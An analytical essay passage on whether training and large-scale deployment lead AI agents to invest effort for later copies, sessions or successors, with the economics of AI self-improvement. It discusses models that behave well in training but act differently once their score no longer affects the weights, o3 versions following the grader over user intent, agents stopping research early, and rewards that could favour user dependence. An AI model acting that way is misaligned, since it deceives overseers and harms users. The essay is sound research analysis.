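This works only if each model's copies use their own notes. If both models share one folder and run equally often, copies will have left notes in half of the last 20 episodes, so every copy gains 10. Copies that write notes then earn 10 − 5 + 10 = 15 and the others earn 10 + 10 = 20, so the developer keeps the model that doesn't invest.

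Krueger and colleagues proposed a safeguard, *context swapping*, that works in the same way. Agents rotate through separate copies of the environment, so the benefit of cooperating goes to the next agent instead of the one that cooperated. This brought cooperation close to its usual low level in most settings, though cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some small populations. No Q-learning agent cooperated more than half the time.

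In a simulated news service, recommending an article made users more interested in its subject. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, but they also changed their users' interests more. Context swapping, which rotated the recommenders among groups of users, made no clear difference to how much those interests changed. The groups had already diverged by the time the recommenders were swapped, so the best recommendations for one group might not suit another.

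Carlsmith cautions that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than the updates inside them. In his example, a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game. The developer selects only once, whereas the inner training adjusts every agent throughout its 100 games. A habit of investing has to survive those adjustments before the developer can select for it.

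### Why varied training favours general strategies

Because copies share weights, training can also spread the effort of learning a strategy over many kinds of task. Suppose each kind of task has its own specialized trick that takes 10 updates to learn, while a general strategy takes 300 updates but works on every kind. With more than 30 kinds of task, learning the general strategy takes fewer updates than learning all the tricks.

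*Physics of RL* models a related competition but leaves out the training effort, which a commenter on the essay suggested adding. Its main example of a general strategy is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and then does it. According to the essay, much of the analysis also applies to other ways of thinking that help across many tasks.

Let p be the probability that the model uses the general strategy, a its average reward when it does, and b its average reward when it relies on specialized tricks. Its expected reward is

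R = pa + (1 − p)b.

The model of training works with log-odds, which for p are x = ln[p/(1 − p)]. Let y and z be the log-odds corresponding to a and b, which both lie between 0 and 1. If training follows the slope of R, then

dx/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)

dy/dt = αpa(1 − a)

dz/dt = β(1 − p)b(1 − b),

where α and β set how quickly the model can improve at each approach. The first equation makes the general strategy more common while it earns more than the specialized tricks. But the other two make each approach improve in proportion to how often the model uses it. If p starts very small, the model mostly practises the specialized tricks, and they may catch up before the general strategy has spread.

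Variety can change the outcome if using the general strategy in one environment also makes the model more likely to use it in others. Suppose there are n similar environments, and a fraction c of each one's effect on x carries over to each of the others. Then x changes 1 + c(n − 1) times as fast as it would with one environment.

As a simple example, suppose the advantage a − b adds up to 2 over training and the specialized tricks don't transfer at all. With one environment, a general strategy that starts at 1 per cent ends at 1.02 per cent. If c is 0.1, it takes about 530 environments to reach 50 per cent. Starting from 0.1 per cent, it takes about 5,060. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, rarer strategies similarly need more varied training before they take over.

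The essay warns against taking its details too seriously, because it sorts every attempt into one of two types and assumes that practice with one approach doesn't improve the other. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

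Some traits do transfer widely. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness improved a model on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI gave versions of o3 conflicting information about what the grader would reward and what users or developers wanted. Versions from later in training more often followed the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

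The equations in *Physics of RL* don't imply that varied training lengthens a model's horizon, because a and b are both rewards within an episode and the equations include nothing that happens after it. A model with a short horizon and one with an unlimited horizon have the same a if they behave alike in training. A general habit of giving up reward to benefit later copies of the model would lower a in every environment, and if that put a below b, more variety would eliminate the habit faster. Varied training can favour a general habit of investing within the episode, such as looking for a pattern before starting on 200 similar steps.

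### If a copy cares about more than its own episode

Even if training doesn't favour investing for later copies, a copy might choose to do it. The simplest reason would be a goal that doesn't depend on which copy achieves it. A copy that just wants reports finished, for example, would weigh the 20 points that later copies gain against the 5 it gives up. It would invest even if it valued each of their points at only slightly more than a quarter of one of its own.

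Training could produce such a goal without directly favouring it. In Carlsmith's example, a model learns to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. Its goal may become to collect as many coins as possible over all time, and training will not correct this if the model still collects as many coins in each episode as it otherwise would.

But copies with the same weights can have different goals. Two copies of a chess program can play each other, each trying to win. An assistant that aims to help "this user" likewise has a different goal in each conversation, and that goal may not depend on what another copy does for someone else.

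A copy that does care about later ones may also have a reason not to invest during training. Its note gains the group 15 points, but the low score it gets for writing the note makes later copies less likely to write their own. If this prevents even two later notes, the group loses 30 points and ends up worse off. Such a copy would skip the note in training but might write one when it believed its score no longer affected the weights. *Scheming AIs* describes similar models, which seek a high score in training for the sake of later goals.

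Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make other selection-related goals plausible. If a copy's goal were for its own habits to persist in the weights, later copies would matter to it only as carriers of those habits. It would have no reason to write a note that lowered its score unless the note did more to preserve those habits than the higher score would have.

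### If similar copies choose alike

A copy that cares only about its own reward might still invest because it expects other copies to choose as it does. Suppose 20 earlier copies with the same weights faced the same choice. If all 21 choose alike, a copy can expect a reward of 25 by writing a note and 10 by not writing one. Krueger and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain informally how selection can favour cooperation, although their agents were far too simple to reason this way.

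The copies don't have to match perfectly. Let q be the amount by which choosing to invest raises the copy's estimate of the chance that each earlier copy invested. The copy then expects 20q more points from their notes, which exceeds the 5 points it gives up if q is more than 25 percentage points.

The main objection is that the earlier copies have already acted. Nothing the copy does now can add a note to the folder, so it will earn 5 more by not writing one. This reasoning follows *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by its effects. *Evidential decision theory* also counts what an action reveals about the world, so it can favour investing.

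Even an evidential reasoner would stop investing once it had counted the notes, because if it finds 12, it will gain 12 points whether or not it writes another. Supporters of *updateless decision theory* might still say it should write one, because they think an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before seeing any evidence.

The copies may also be less alike than they seem. They have different prompts, their outputs are partly random, and training may have changed the weights since the earlier copies ran. A copy that reasons this way during training and writes a note also scores 5 less than attempts without one, so training makes both the note and the reasoning behind it less common.

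### If a copy doesn't know which episode it is in

A copy might also consider the choice without knowing whether it is the one that writes the note or one of the 20 that benefit. Its average gain from a policy of writing notes would then be (20 − 5)/21, or about 0.71 points, so it would favour that policy.

However, only the copy that has the chance to write a note has to choose, and by then it knows that it will bear the loss and later copies will get the gain. It has a reason to follow the policy only if it cares about those copies or treats the earlier choice as binding.

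A more practical uncertainty is where the current episode ends. Software that runs an agent may restart it in a new session partway through a long task, with only its earlier notes. The agent may be unsure whether the next 20 sessions will continue its own task or work on someone else's. If it cares about its own task and thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that those sessions will continue it, the note is worth writing.

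The agent could often tell from its instructions, or from files left by earlier sessions, whether its task will continue. Training can then teach it to write notes only when they will help its own task. If the agent can't tell, it has to learn one rule for both cases. Suppose the training method credits later sessions of the same task, and more than a quarter of the chances to write a note come in tasks that continue. Writing notes then gets more reward on average, so the agent will learn to write them every time, even when only other copies benefit.

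## Does deployment at scale restore the incentive, and for whom?

A copy that gives up 5 points to write a note for 20 later copies may gain nothing itself, but the developer collects the results of all 21 tasks. Developers can also give an improvement to every user at almost no extra cost. Suppose a software change costs $100,000 to develop and saves a tenth of a cent per answer. It breaks even after 100 million answers. Someone who asks ten questions a day would need more than 27,000 years to recover the money, while a company that answers a billion questions a day would need less than two and a half hours.

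According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs its models, which cut the cost of serving them by 20 per cent. More than a billion people use OpenAI's products each week. If serving each of them cost $5 a year, a 20 per cent cut would save only $1 per person a year but more than $1 billion in total.

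### When is a 1 per cent speedup worth $2,500?

The NanoGPT speedrun, the training competition that METR studied, gives an idea of how much training a developer has to do before such work pays. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the human labour behind each further 1 per cent speedup at about $2,500. If a developer will spend S dollars on training runs that benefit, the speedup saves 0.01S, so it is worthwhile if

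0.01S > $2,500, or S > $250,000.

One run of the speedrun takes about 86 seconds on eight chips. That costs about 48 cents at $2.50 per chip per hour, the price used in *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at AI research. The work of speeding up the run therefore pays only if the same method also speeds up larger training runs.

The $2,500 is a rough estimate. METR (2026) interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who recalled spending about 140 hours on six changes that together saved 9.8 per cent. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other changes and arrived at 16 hours per 1 per cent, at $150 an hour. This estimate excludes most of the time people spent thinking about ideas in general, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year. METR also tried $1,000 and $10,000 per 1 per cent, which would move the break-even point to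 $100,000 and $1 million.

The effort needed for each 1 per cent cut in training time stayed about the same as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If that holds for a developer with $500,000 of training to do, it should keep improving the method until the training costs $250,000. This takes 69 steps of 1 per cent, or about $173,000 of work, which brings the total to $423,000. Another step would cost more than it saved. A developer with less than $250,000 of training to do should not start. Cheaper training may also lead a developer to do more of it, which justifies further improvement, as with the firms that buy information in Wilson's model.

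### Savings across a company's computers

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a system for improving programs. A person gives it instructions, a starting program and an automatic test that scores programs. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

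One of its results is a simple rule for deciding which machine in Google's data centres should run which job. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the rule recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average. At that rate, a company with a million machines would gain 7,000 machines' worth of computing, while a company with 100 would gain less than one machine's worth, which might not justify the effort of setting up the search.

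*Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve also produced a 23 per cent speedup in one of the low-level programs that Google uses to train its Gemini models. If that program takes 5 per cent of the training time, the speedup shortens the whole run by about 1 per cent, which is worth about $1 million on a $100 million run. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes, so Gemini helped make its own successors cheaper to train.

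### Choosing a model's size by how much people will use it

The amount of use a developer expects also affects which model it should train. A model with more *parameters* (weights) usually performs better but needs more computation for every token it reads or writes. A smaller model can reach the same quality if it trains on more data. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 describe how to get the best model from a given amount of training computation, but they don't include the computation needed to serve users afterwards.

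Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added it. A model with N parameters needs about 6N operations for each token in training and 2N for each token in use, so the total is

6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens in use).

The developer wants the model size and amount of training data that give the required quality with the fewest total operations across training and use. In one example, a developer who would otherwise train a model with 13 billion parameters expects users to need 2 trillion tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on more data instead saves 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17 per cent of the total.

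The break-even point follows from these figures. The smaller model saves 2 × 6 billion = 12 billion operations per token, or 2.4 × 10²² over 2 trillion tokens. Since the net saving is 1.7 × 10²², the extra training must take 0.7 × 10²². The developer recovers it after

0.7 × 10²²/(12 × 10⁹) ≈ 580 billion tokens.

If users turn out to need only 200 billion, the developer would have done better with the larger model. Sardana and colleagues point out that their method depends on whether developers can estimate demand before they train.

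Light use barely changes the best model size. If a model needs to match the quality that the Chinchilla laws predict for 7 billion parameters, and will process 100 billion tokens in use, the best size is 6 billion. If it needs to match the quality predicted for 30 billion parameters, and will process 10 trillion tokens, the best size is 13.6 billion, with 2.84 times as much training data, and the total saving is 28 per cent. Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models and found that small models keep improving with so much data, but more slowly than formulas based on ordinary training runs predict, so the savings from very long training may be smaller too.

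Size isn't the only thing a developer can adjust. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) extends the Chinchilla laws to a model's internal design, which also affects how much computation each answer takes. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, consider models that attempt each problem several times. With a fixed amount of computation per problem, a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

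1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a small model succeeds on 40 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, at least one of two attempts will succeed 64 per cent of the time, while one attempt by a large model might succeed 50 per cent of the time. This calculation overstates the gain when some problems are much harder than others. A model that always solves the same 40 per cent of problems gains nothing from a second attempt. Roberts and colleagues allow for such differences and still find that developers who expect repeated attempts should train much smaller models for much longer. They tested this on models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the recommendation for the largest models is an extrapolation.

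### When rivals can copy the improvement

The developer doesn't always keep the gains. *The economics of information* (Arrow, 1996) argues that information is easy to pass on once someone has it, which makes it difficult to turn into property and weakens the incentive to create it. Suppose ten firms each have $100,000 of training to do. A 1 per cent speedup would save them $10,000 in total for $2,500 of work, but each firm would save only $1,000 and so has no reason to do the work alone. A line of selfish agents faces the same problem.

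Copying also takes some effort. METR estimates that an original change to the speedrun takes roughly eight times as much effort per 1 per cent improvement as a borrowed one. At that ratio, a rival might reproduce a $2,500 invention for about $300. A large developer may still invest even if everybody copies it, because the invention saves money on its own training. But it loses its advantage over rivals, and competition may then force it to pass the saving on to customers.

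Secrecy protects the advantage. When METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". McCandlish presented the second reason as a matter of safety, but based on Arrow's argument, we would expect the same concern from a firm that has paid for such information.

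### When the model is soon replaced

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An improvement that exists only in one model's weights has to make up for the extra training before the next model replaces it. If users of the 7-billion-parameter model need 5 billion tokens a day, the developer recovers the extra training after about four months, compared with 12 days at 50 billion tokens a day. Heavy use can therefore make up for a model's short life, though the falling price of AI reduces the value of each saving over time.

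Better training methods and serving software can last longer, because the developer can reuse them for the next model. The $250,000 of training that a 1 per cent speedup needs can therefore be spread over several models.

### When savings don't carry over to larger systems

Some methods from the speedrun do work elsewhere. Other developers have widely adopted Muon, a way of adjusting a model's weights during training that contributors invented for NanoGPT. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* describes research on algorithms from 2012 to 2023 which found that new methods saved proportionally more as computation grew. A test on a small model can therefore underestimate a method's value to a large developer.

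Other changes work only on the system they were tuned for. The speedrun's maintainer described AI agents' contributions as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. If only a tenth of a 1 per cent speedup carries over, the training spend needed to break even rises from $250,000 to $2.5 million. If the effect doubles at a larger scale, it falls to $125,000.

Finding out which of these applies can be the largest expense. METR notes that a developer may not know how well a training method works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on training. If the test costs $1 million, a 1 per cent saving must apply to more than $100 million of later training to recover that cost, and the $2,500 of labour adds little to the total.

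### How much do developers invest, and how much of the work does AI do?

Despite these limits, developers are investing heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, that would pay for 16 hours of human work. OpenAI presumably pays less than the list price, but its researchers clearly value the agents. The median researcher said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the agents for three months.

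OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

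According to the same article, the researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

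METR found that models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with high uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of AI's contribution came from helping human researchers, and a smaller part came from fully autonomous work.

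AI agents can also make it worthwhile to look for improvements that would be too expensive for people to find. METR defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which a person and the agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. On the speedrun, the horizon was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. On four of the research tasks in *TasteVal*, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts at lower cost throughout the range tested, so it had no expenditure horizon within that range. If agents could do the speedrun work for a tenth of what people charge, a 1 per cent speedup would pay for itself after $25,000 of training instead of $250,000.

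Part of the developer's return comes from using each improved model to build the next. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this would make progress accelerate, without more researchers or computing, only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its models, whose score had risen by 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) − 1). Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure too high, but they think the gain per point is increasing. Their calculation predates METR's findings about Anthropic.

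### What does the agent get out of it?

The 20 per cent saving on serving goes to OpenAI and perhaps to its customers. A copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that cares only about its current task gains nothing when later answers become cheaper. OpenAI could use the saving to give later copies 25 per cent more computation for the same money but, as with the notes, this matters to the first copy only if it cares about later copies.

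A developer can avoid the problem by making the improvement itself the task. An agent told to speed up the serving software has a reason to do so even if its horizon ends when it submits the code, just as a myopic agent will write a script if the user rewards it for doing so. Only the developer needs a long horizon, to see that the task is worth assigning.

Agents assigned to improve AI often stop well before they have to. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents could check their remaining time and money at any time. Both projects ended with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. In one, the agent declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. METR had to prompt its speedrun agents to continue because they often declared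 themselves finished early.

An agent that wanted better AI for its own sake would probably not leave so much of its budget unused, but this is weak evidence about what the agents want. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* attributes the unused budgets to poor judgement of how much an agent can do in a few hours. Stopping early may also be sensible in some cases. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave each of ten agents 1,000 hours of GPU time to train a model. Four used more than 90 per cent of it, while Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 hours. People still preferred the model Gemini trained to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000 hours. Across all ten agents, models trained with more GPU time did not tend to get better ratings.

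### Improvement as a service

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that AI can improve without an agent that wants it to. He describes AI research as a collection of tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code and testing the results. AI systems can automate these tasks as services, each working on a bounded problem with limited time and resources. The services can help produce better services, so AI technology as a whole improves quickly without any single system improving itself or pursuing long-term goals.

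If Drexler is right, short horizons might still make individual systems safer, but nobody could rely on them to slow AI development.

AlphaEvolve fits this account well. A person sets the problem it works on, and the score measures only how well each program solves that problem. OpenAI's research has a similar division of labour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people set priorities and judge results, and that agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August 2026.

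But dividing research into bounded tasks takes human effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months learning to state mathematical problems so that AlphaEvolve could solve them. A question that made sense to a mathematician often didn't lead the system towards a good solution. An agent that could choose and reformulate its own problems would save much of this effort, so developers have a reason to build one. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

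### Agents with long assignments

The opposing view is that useful agents will acquire longer horizons because developers and users give them longer tasks. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that researched neural network design over about ten weeks. People intervened at recorded points and spent one or two hours a day checking that it was still working properly.

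A project this long gives the agent plenty of time to recover an investment. The agent was active for about 10 per cent of the ten weeks, or roughly 170 hours. If it spends the first five hours on a tool, the tool only has to reduce the remaining work by about 3 per cent to make up the time. Because the rest of the ten weeks went on training runs and waiting for computers, halving the agent's working time would shorten the project by only 5 per cent. Reducing the training and waiting time by a fifth would shorten it by 18 per cent.

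A ten-week assignment only requires the agent to care about results within those ten weeks, so Drexler could describe it as a large bounded task. Such assignments would count against his view if training on them gave the agent goals that outlast the work, or if an assignment had no end, as with "keep making our models better".

### Personal agents with lasting memory

A personal agent that looks after the same person's email and appointments for years may have no fixed end to its work either. Suppose it takes the agent two hours to learn how the person likes things done, and this saves a minute a day. After 120 days, the time saved equals the time spent learning. One person's preferences are of little use to anyone else, so the developer can't spread those two hours over a billion users, and all the benefit has to come from later work for the same person.

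People seem to use AI more as they get used to it. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's users sent about 50 per cent more messages a day six months after opening an account than in the first month, and tried twice as many kinds of task. If the messages are spread evenly, each kind of task gets a quarter fewer. This favours knowledge about the person, which helps with every task, over a tool that helps with only one.

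Memory can carry the lesson into later sessions, but an agent that cares only about the current session has no reason to write notes for them. A developer could change this by scoring the agent on how satisfied the user is after six months and crediting the notes it wrote in the first week. That score would also reward anything else that keeps users satisfied, including making them dependent on the agent.

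Memory can store goals as well as lessons. If a user tells the agent in January to keep the year's spending below $20,000, and the agent saves that instruction, it will read it at the start of every later session. Even though each session is short and the model's weights haven't changed, an agent that follows the instruction has a reason to spend an hour in January building a budgeting tool that it will use until December. That reason disappears if the user deletes the instruction, whereas a long-term goal acquired in training would remain in the weights of every copy.
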